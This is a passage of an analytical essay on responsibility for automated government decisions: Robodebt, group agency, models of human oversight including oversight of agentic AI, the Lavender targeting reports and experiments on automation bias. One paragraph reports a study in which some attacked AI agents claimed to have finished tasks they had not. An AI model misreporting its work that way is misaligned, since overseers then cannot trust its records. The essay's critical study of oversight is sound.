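From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of her findings. The department's system compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year, even for people who had worked only part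 of it.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, and has no work for the other 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$530 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She is entitled to the full A$530 she receives each fortnight, so she owes nothing. But the system averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would be entitled to only A$80, so the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her for A$5,850 and may add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

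The error doesn't cancel out over the year. Averaging also halves her income in the fortnights when she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so she has nothing to set against the debt. The method works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. It doesn't work for students, as the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

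Before Robodebt, the department had compared these records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it, and the department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. People had to account for wages from as long as five years earlier, although the department told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

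In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

### What each office knew

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice by late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The law based each payment on what a person had actually earned in that fortnight. In February 2015 officials at Human Services told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that the officials should develop the proposal and work on the legal change. By 3 March the draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It didn't mention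 averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

Over the next four years several offices had a chance to stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove what anyone had earned. Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

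The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017. Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. When he asked about the conflicting advice of 2014, senior officials told him that the scheme had changed since then, which was untrue. He reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Cabinet and the Ombudsman had both relied on the departments, and ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

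This changed only when recipients went to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the court made a declaration to the same effect.

Holmes named individuals as well as departments. Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services from the start of the scheme until 2017, said the omissions from the Cabinet proposal were an oversight. According to The Canberra Times' *Key bureaucrats identified in robodebt report*, Holmes thought such an oversight would have been extraordinary for someone of Campbell's seniority. The Northern Daily Leader quotes Holmes's finding that Campbell "did nothing of substance" when she received information that exposed the scheme's illegality. Holmes also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, and she rejected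 part of his evidence as untrue.

### A rule that anyone could check

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Robodebt, which didn't learn and had no hidden weights. Anyone could reproduce its central step by dividing by 26. The lawyers of 2014, the tribunal members and the welfare charities all saw what was wrong with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes a judgment in which Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers that many recipients don't have a steady income.

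Recipients could not work out how the department had calculated their debts, because officials had written the notices without explaining it. A more transparent algorithm would not have fixed that omission.

People can interpret even a simple rule differently. Two of the officials who developed the scheme believed that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the averaging staff had occasionally used before, often with the recipient's agreement. Holmes and the National Anti-Corruption Commission both accepted that this belief was honest, but it was badly mistaken. Independent legal advice would probably have corrected it.

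### Refunds and settlements

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. The government that took office in 2022 uses a broader count of more than 500,000 victims (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The New Daily (2024) reports that the scheme was also linked to several suicides.

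The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. Press figures for the settlement differ widely. The New Daily (2023) put it at A$1.2 billion, and a year later at A$1.8 billion. These totals include refunds and cancelled debts. The compensation itself was A$112 million, including legal costs. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence about what officials had known, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

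### What happened to the officials

Sixteen public servants went before the Public Service Commissioner, who can discipline them. In 2024 he found that Campbell had breached the service's code of conduct 12 times. Her breaches included failing to seek legal advice, failing to inform the responsible minister and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny. She had resigned the year before, so he could no longer impose a penalty.

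Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* gives the commission's reasons, including the risk of inconsistent outcomes and its lack of power to impose sanctions. The commission reconsidered after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025.

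Her report, published in March 2026, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution. Their key admissions to the Commission are not admissible in a criminal court, and the remaining evidence was not strong enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

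The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, were not corrupt. It disagreed with Holmes on Morrison because of how Cabinet works. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio that year, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six weeks or more. Its members worked from summaries by the finance department and usually paid little attention to the attached proposals. Morrison's department had certified that no legislation was needed. The Commission thought that if he had asked why its advice had changed, he would probably have received a reassuring answer that he could reasonably have accepted.

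Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the NACC's report also showed that his evidence about averaging was not untrue. This slightly overstates what the NACC found. It found the facts less clear than Holmes had, but considered it unnecessary to decide whether anyone had told him before the Cabinet decision that averaging was an established practice.

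The Commission's reasoning about Morrison is plausible, but it also describes the problem of many hands well. The person formally responsible for the proposal had no time to check it, and the people who had time either misled others or accepted what they were told. The Commission says that a minister is ultimately responsible for such a failure even when not personally at fault. Thompson distrusted this kind of responsibility at the top because it need not have any consequences for the minister.

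Someone found "not corrupt" may still have done something wrong. Corruption under the Australian statute requires something like dishonesty or abuse of office, and the Commission agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of what it called serious maladministration. Most of the people who contributed to Robodebt were probably careless, deferential or in a hurry. Under Thompson's test, many of them would still be responsible, because they could have asked a lawyer.

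### Holding the organisation responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be morally responsible, in addition to its members. Their argument depends on the fact that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers at an agency must decide whether to launch a fraud-detection system, and the agency's policy is to launch if the system is both lawful and accurate enough.

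| | Lawful? | Accurate enough? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each condition separately, both conditions pass and the agency launches the system, although two of the three think it shouldn't. The dissenters each voted honestly and lost, and the first manager may have made an excusable mistake. List and Pettit would attribute the decision to the agency. They consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge what is at stake, and controls what it does. If we blamed only individuals, people could organise themselves so that nobody would be to blame for terrible decisions.

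In the Robodebt case, the Commonwealth could provide remedies that individual officials could not, which is a reason to hold it responsible as well as them. No official could have refunded A$746 million. The Commonwealth also keeps its debts and records after officials retire, and it can change its procedures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, most of them to institutions. One was that every budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question.

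But the three managers are a poor model for what happened in 2015. The managers knew the facts when they voted, whereas Withnell misled his colleagues and Cabinet never learned that the scheme involved averaging. Saying only that "the Commonwealth" failed would leave out both facts.

Critics object that group responsibility shelters individuals, and the timing of the Robodebt settlement supports them. Because the government settled on the day of the trial, no official had to give evidence. When Murphy considered the settlement in 2021, he saw little in the material before him to show that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He recalled the saying that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. Two years later, after an inquiry involving 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents, Holmes reported dishonesty and collusion. The public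 learned this because a new government had chosen to hold the inquiry. Taxpayers, including some of the scheme's victims, funded the compensation.

List and Pettit can reply that they never meant group responsibility to replace individual responsibility. Members may also be to blame for how they set up the group, for what they did in its name or for going along with it. The two kinds of responsibility are compatible, but an organisation that can pay to end a case has little reason to look for the members at fault. A settlement could require the organisation to publish who decided what, and on whose advice.

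Institutional reform has been slow too. Holmes recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, the attorney-general's department finished consulting on a framework in January 2025 but has not said when it will publish a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision and to explain it. The same article reports that the Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, has warned about a tool that determines how much home care older Australians receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it may not correct the result.

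## What human oversight must include to carry responsibility

The Australian home-care assessors, like the reviewer in the cleaner's case, are there to catch the tool's mistakes. Organisations that automate decisions often reassure the public that a person remains "in the loop". Whether that person can carry responsibility for the result depends on what she can see and change, and when.

### In, on and over the loop

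A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, as the reviewer does when she confirms a suspension. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and intervenes if something goes wrong. If the agency let its software suspend payments while a supervisor watched a dashboard with a stop button, the supervisor would be on the loop. A person over the loop sets the system's goals and limits beforehand and lets it work within them, as a manager does by forbidding the software to suspend anyone with children.

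Terms such as "human in the loop" go back to control engineering. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied how people could operate undersea robots. He distinguished steering a robot directly from supervisory control, in which a computer handles the details and a person gives it instructions and watches the results. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of one of his diagrams, in which readings flow from a sensor to a controller, commands flow back to a motor, and a longer circuit runs through a person. A benefits office has no such circuit, because a reviewer who approves a suspension usually never learns whether the claimant was honest. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of a human in the loop that makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does.

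Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. People in or on the loop mostly monitor and intervene, while people over the loop mostly plan, teach and learn.

Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the tasks people do worst. She has to watch for rare faults, although attention to a quiet display fades within about half an hour. She has to take over in an emergency, using skills she no longer practises. If her employer installed the computer because it decides faster and better than she does, she can't check its decisions as it makes them. Similarly, a reviewer who never works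 out a claimant's entitlement by hand will slowly lose the ability to notice when one is wrong.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats use "meaningful human control" to describe the control they want people to keep over weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person who helped design or operate the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

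A system can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a council inherits a program that pays heating grants. The program compares earnings week by week, pauses a grant only when someone has undeclared income, and restores it when the evidence changes. The contractor who wrote it has gone out of business, and the council's staff know only how to restart it. Nobody can say how it would handle a self-employed applicant. The program tracks the right reasons, at least in ordinary cases, but what it does can't be traced to anyone who understands it.

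Now suppose the director of the benefits agency studies the fraud software closely. He learns that it compares wages by calendar month and cannot detect late pay, and he signs a statement accepting responsibility for its results. Those results can then be traced to him. But the software still doesn't track the relevant difference, because it would suspend the cleaner's benefits whether she had lied or her employer had paid late.

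Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, follow Herman Veluwenkamp in counting only the reasons that bear on the decision, whether or not they move the person in charge. This rules out defending the director by saying that the software tracks his reasons because he mainly wants fewer open files. The agency exists to pay people what the law entitles them to, so the director has a reason to care about late wages even if he doesn't.

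Baum and colleagues also borrow a distinction between reasons close to an action and reasons further from it. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and merge correctly at every junction, yet still drive in a way that doesn't fit its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A person who checks single actions can easily miss this kind of failure.

### A reviewer with two minutes a file

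Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and the people around it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what the individual overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. If the agency cuts the time the cleaner's reviewer has for each file from twelve minutes to two, she has to clear 240 files in an eight-hour day.

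She has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the outcome. A working override button gives her this power, even if her manager dislikes her using it. Sterz and colleagues contrast such unattractive options with "pseudo-options", like a stop button connected to nothing. Her override would be a pseudo-option if the software reinstated each suspension overnight because the score was still above 80. Assuming her override works, she has causal power, because two minutes are enough to press the button.

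Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. She doesn't need to know everything, but she can't discover the payroll fault in two minutes on a screen that leaves out February. This is the requirement she most clearly fails to meet, and more time would help only if she could also see the missing month or telephone the employer. The score may make matters worse, because people who see a high score first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. One remedy is to show her the score only after she has formed her own view of the file, which would take more than two minutes.

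A reviewer has self-control if she can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. Even a quick decision can meet this condition, as when a worker hits the stop button because a robot arm is swinging towards a colleague. But exhaustion and tedium can take self-control away. The reviewer probably has it in the morning but not by late afternoon, when she may be pressing a key on her two-hundredth file without deciding anything.

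Finally, she must want to prevent wrongful suspensions, while giving due weight to other interests such as recovering public money. The agency can undermine this intention even in a well-meaning reviewer. If it ranks reviewers by files closed, or requires a written report for every override but none for an approval, it gives her a reason to approve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the same four conditions to job design, suggests that more satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though it can't correct ill will.

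Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A university admissions overseer who marks down Black applicants out of racism can meet the first three. He is fully responsible for what he does, but his intentions make him useless as a safeguard. The two-minute reviewer may have excellent intentions, but she isn't responsible for missing the payroll fault, because she had no way to know about it. People in her position seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had contributed less to the crash.

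A manager who sets a quota that gives a reviewer two minutes per case, and who knows what a person can check in that time, is responsible for the errors she has no way to catch. The reviewer is still responsible for what she could have done, such as telling the manager that the checks had become impossible.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. An agency could use this vagueness to claim that two minutes of review is enough, but it would have to support that claim with evidence, for instance by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

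### Fixing the limits before an agent acts

A reviewer at least receives one file at a time, whereas the AI agents that Baum and colleagues consider may take dozens of small actions an hour. In their example, the head of a research group uses an agent to sort her correspondence, draft replies and arrange meetings. She gains little from the agent if she approves every message, but she will learn of harm too late if she looks only at monthly totals.

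They propose that she do much of her oversight beforehand, by writing what they call a normative agenda. It states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when no rule settles the case, and when it must stop and ask her. Her duties as a supervisor of students and a university employee already supply much of this.

The work has three phases. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda, perhaps testing a draft on simulated cases. At runtime, the agent acts within it, while technical limits block forbidden actions and return certain cases to her. In the inspection phase, she reads the record and revises the agenda for the next round. Suppose she finds that the agent declined many meetings in one week, each for a sensible reason such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Most of the refusals went to students, because they tend to ask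 at short notice. Together, the refusals broke her commitment to supervising students, which she had never thought to write down.

Baum and colleagues identify four ways this can fail and say who must answer for each. The examples here involve an imagined benefits agent.

| Failure | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda says nothing about late wages | The manager who wrote it |
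| Translation | The software reduces "take care with irregular earners" to a three-day delay | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent suspends a payment that the agenda protects | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the month's suspensions, or nobody can make sense of the logs | The manager if she didn't read them, the provider if the logs are unreadable |

The person in charge is strictly answerable for harm even if everyone took proper care. Kiener, one of the paper's authors, had already defended this sense of strict answerability.

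Inspecting the record afterwards would come too late for the cleaner, who would already have missed her rent. A good agenda for a benefits agent would make it stop and ask a human reviewer before every suspension, so all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions would apply again. Baum and colleagues accept this, because they mean advance limits to complement case-by-case checks. Their account also covers only one person supervising her own agents, and they leave institutions for later work. In a benefits agency, one official might write the agenda and another read the logs, which would bring back the problem of many hands.

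One objection concerns moral luck, the way events outside a person's control seem to affect how much blame she deserves. Two managers might write the same careful agenda, but only one might meet a case it doesn't cover. Critics could say that the scheme turns her bad luck into a fault, because people will now call her agenda inadequate. Baum and colleagues reply that both managers are answerable for whatever happens within their roles, and that the unlucky one is to blame only if she should have anticipated the case. This is right in principle, but a missing clause looks obvious once someone has been hurt, so investigators would need to ask what a careful manager could have known when writing the agenda.

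The other objection is that agendas, logs and revision records can create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce all of them on schedule without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that their scheme doesn't prevent this, and claim only that it makes the pretence easier to detect. A reader can see whether an agenda gives reasons or just lists rules, and whether anyone revised it after a month of poor results.

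However, detection depends on truthful records. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which testers attacked working agents and found that some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They infer that present systems don't meet their requirements, and that organisations should delay high-risk uses of agents until the systems do.

### Twenty seconds for a target

Oversight matters most where a mistake can kill someone. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark as many as 37,000 suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the army did not require them to examine why the system had marked someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Opinio Juris'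 *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

According to +972, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people the system marked, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have checked the entire list in about 206 hours.

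The Israeli military denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It describes the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully verify +972's claims without access to the military's systems.

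Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly consistent, since in both, software gathers the data and a person approves the target. They differ over what that person did. The military cites its directives, while the officers describe what they say happened, and an army can have a strict rule that its staff don't follow.

If the officers are right, the check failed most clearly on epistemic access. It relied on the assumption that the militants were men, so it could catch the error when the system had marked a woman but not when it had marked the wrong man. The check also failed the tracking condition, because an approval based on sex would have been the same whether or not the man was a fighter.

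The officers seem to have had causal power, since they could reject a target, but their self-control and intentions are harder to judge from a few interviews. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, some of them told The Guardian that before the war several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, but once it began, superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. An officer under that pressure has a strong reason not to look for mistakes, which is at least a role conflict. One officer said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier.

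Someone would still be responsible for the deaths. An officer who approved a strike knowing that he hadn't examined the evidence could not plead ignorance, for the same reason that a drunk driver can't plead loss of control. Commanders who adopted the list knowing its error rate had more knowledge and power than he did, so under the tracing condition the strikes trace back to them.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

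Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on them at the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

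According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

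The experts will also have to decide how much a person must do before a weapon no longer counts as autonomous. By the officers' account, a person approved every target on the Lavender list, so a ban limited to weapons that attack without human approval would not have covered Lavender. A stricter definition would have to specify what the person must know and how much time they must have to learn it. Such a definition would be hard to pass. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports.

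## What experiments show about people who review machine decisions

Rules about what reviewers must know and how much time they must have are based on the assumption that reviewers will then catch the machine's errors. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and later with judges, pathologists and child-welfare staff. Fewer have studied whether reviewers feel responsible for what they approve, or whether other people blame them for it.

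### Wrong prompts in a simulated cockpit

In the best-known experiment, published in 1999, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes the setup. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or they passed a marker on the map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the map and gauges never were.

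Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted them. Psychologists call both kinds of mistake automation bias. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine gives no alert, and a commission error is following the machine despite contrary evidence.

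Yet the students with the aid did better overall because the aid was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An employer who looked only at the total would have good reason to install the aid, but the new errors would fall on people whose cases the machine got wrong, such as the cleaner in the benefits case.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. Afterwards, they estimated that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when 94 percent were. Those who said it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

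In a second experiment with 144 students, pairs missed as many unannounced events as students working alone, so an agency can't assume that a second reviewer will help. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help either. Training affected how often students followed wrong instructions, but not how many events they missed.

Professionals made similar mistakes in simulated flights described by Aviation Today (2000), where nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire, and the pilots later said that the warning alone was not enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, so a reviewer's honest account of why she approved something may be unreliable. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*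 (2010), a review of this research, both experts and novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

### Risk scores, race and selective adherence

Unlike a pilot, who can check a warning against a gauge, a judge who doubts a risk score can't look up what the defendant will do. In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but much less accurately than the score alone. The score reduced false alarms about both black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race.

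In 2023, the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments conducted in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The result was the same in the second, with 904 people. But participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it was unfavourable and the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The pattern was about as strong when the advice came from the human expert, so using an algorithm did not cause or prevent it.

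The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal.

American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently detained defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and that they were often harsher to black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. *Man and machine* reports that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges would depart from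 an algorithm's sentencing advice. This pattern suggests prejudice but doesn't prove it, because judges see facts that a score omits, and some of those facts may correlate with race. It also shows that a high override rate is poor evidence of good oversight.

### Smaller effects in newer studies

In recent experiments, people followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students did. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified aircraft with the help of a guide, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with Skitka's 65 percent because the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may partly explain why they resisted it.

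*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, AI advice moved an expert's estimate across an important threshold of 25 percent. The advice corrected 29 wrong judgments and spoiled 38 correct ones, so on this measure the experts would have got nine more right without it. Under time pressure, the share of spoiled judgments stayed at about 7 percent, but those judgments were less accurate. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, and whether advice helps more than it harms in any such study depends on how often it is wrong.

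*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and offers an explanation for the difference. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting reoffending. Three of the nine gave experts a task from their own work, as did all four studies that found no bias, and the evidence of bias in those three was much weaker. Some of the bias in earlier experiments may therefore have arisen because participants had little reason to check the machine's decisions.

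People doing real work don't always have a reason to check, though. Green cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work.

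### Reviewers who improved on the machine

Some of the best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a program shows them a risk score for each. For a time, the program showed some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the reviewer in the benefits case, they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them.

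Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the rest did better. If a court let every judge override, most overrides would be bad, but banning them would also lose the good ones. To identify the judges who override well, the court would have to track how their decisions turned out, which is hard because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

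Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, though it can do so and still improve on the unaided person, as in Green and Chen's experiment. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better than people, but where it was not, the combination did better than either alone. Reviewers therefore seem to add most to accuracy where they are already good at the task. Employers often buy software because they think it outperforms their staff, and if they are right, adding a reviewer may make decisions less accurate.

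### Who feels responsible

*Don't blame me*, by Cedric Faas and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether reviewers feel responsible. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone that got into trouble, for example in bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the participant's group, and greyed out any others. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights. The last flight crashed whatever participants did, so that all of them experienced a failure.

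Participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also chose faster and more accurately, which is unsurprising because their only option was correct. Responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among the other three groups. Designers could therefore remove several bad options without weakening the overseer's sense of responsibility, but in this experiment accuracy improved only when a single option remained.

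The last flight also shows that people can feel more responsible without having more control. Participants with six options had no more power to save that drone than those with one, so if they felt more responsible for the crash, it was because they appeared to have a choice. An organisation could exploit this by giving a reviewer options that make no difference, and she might blame herself for an outcome she could not have changed.

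The study's abstract and results section conflict on whether people without a choice shift responsibility to the machine. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results section reports a significant effect. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups.

Feeling responsible may make people more careful. Mosier and colleagues found that telling some pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Other research, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that social accountability reduced automation bias, so imposing accountability may sometimes work.

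### Who gets the blame

Outsiders may blame a reviewer whether or not she feels responsible. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. This only partly supports Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because participants blamed a machine that had made a mistake more than a human driver who had not.

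In 2021, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha studied how people assign responsibility for bail decisions. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same decision, but assigned humans more of other kinds of responsibility, such as duties for the future. They expected both AI systems and humans to justify their decisions.

These experiments used invented cases with the facts laid out. In a real case, the organisations involved help decide which facts the public hears. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the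 time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies had more say over whether officers would use such a system.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues roughly as follows:

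1. Oversight rules let governments use algorithms they would not trust alone, on the assumption that a person will correct the errors.
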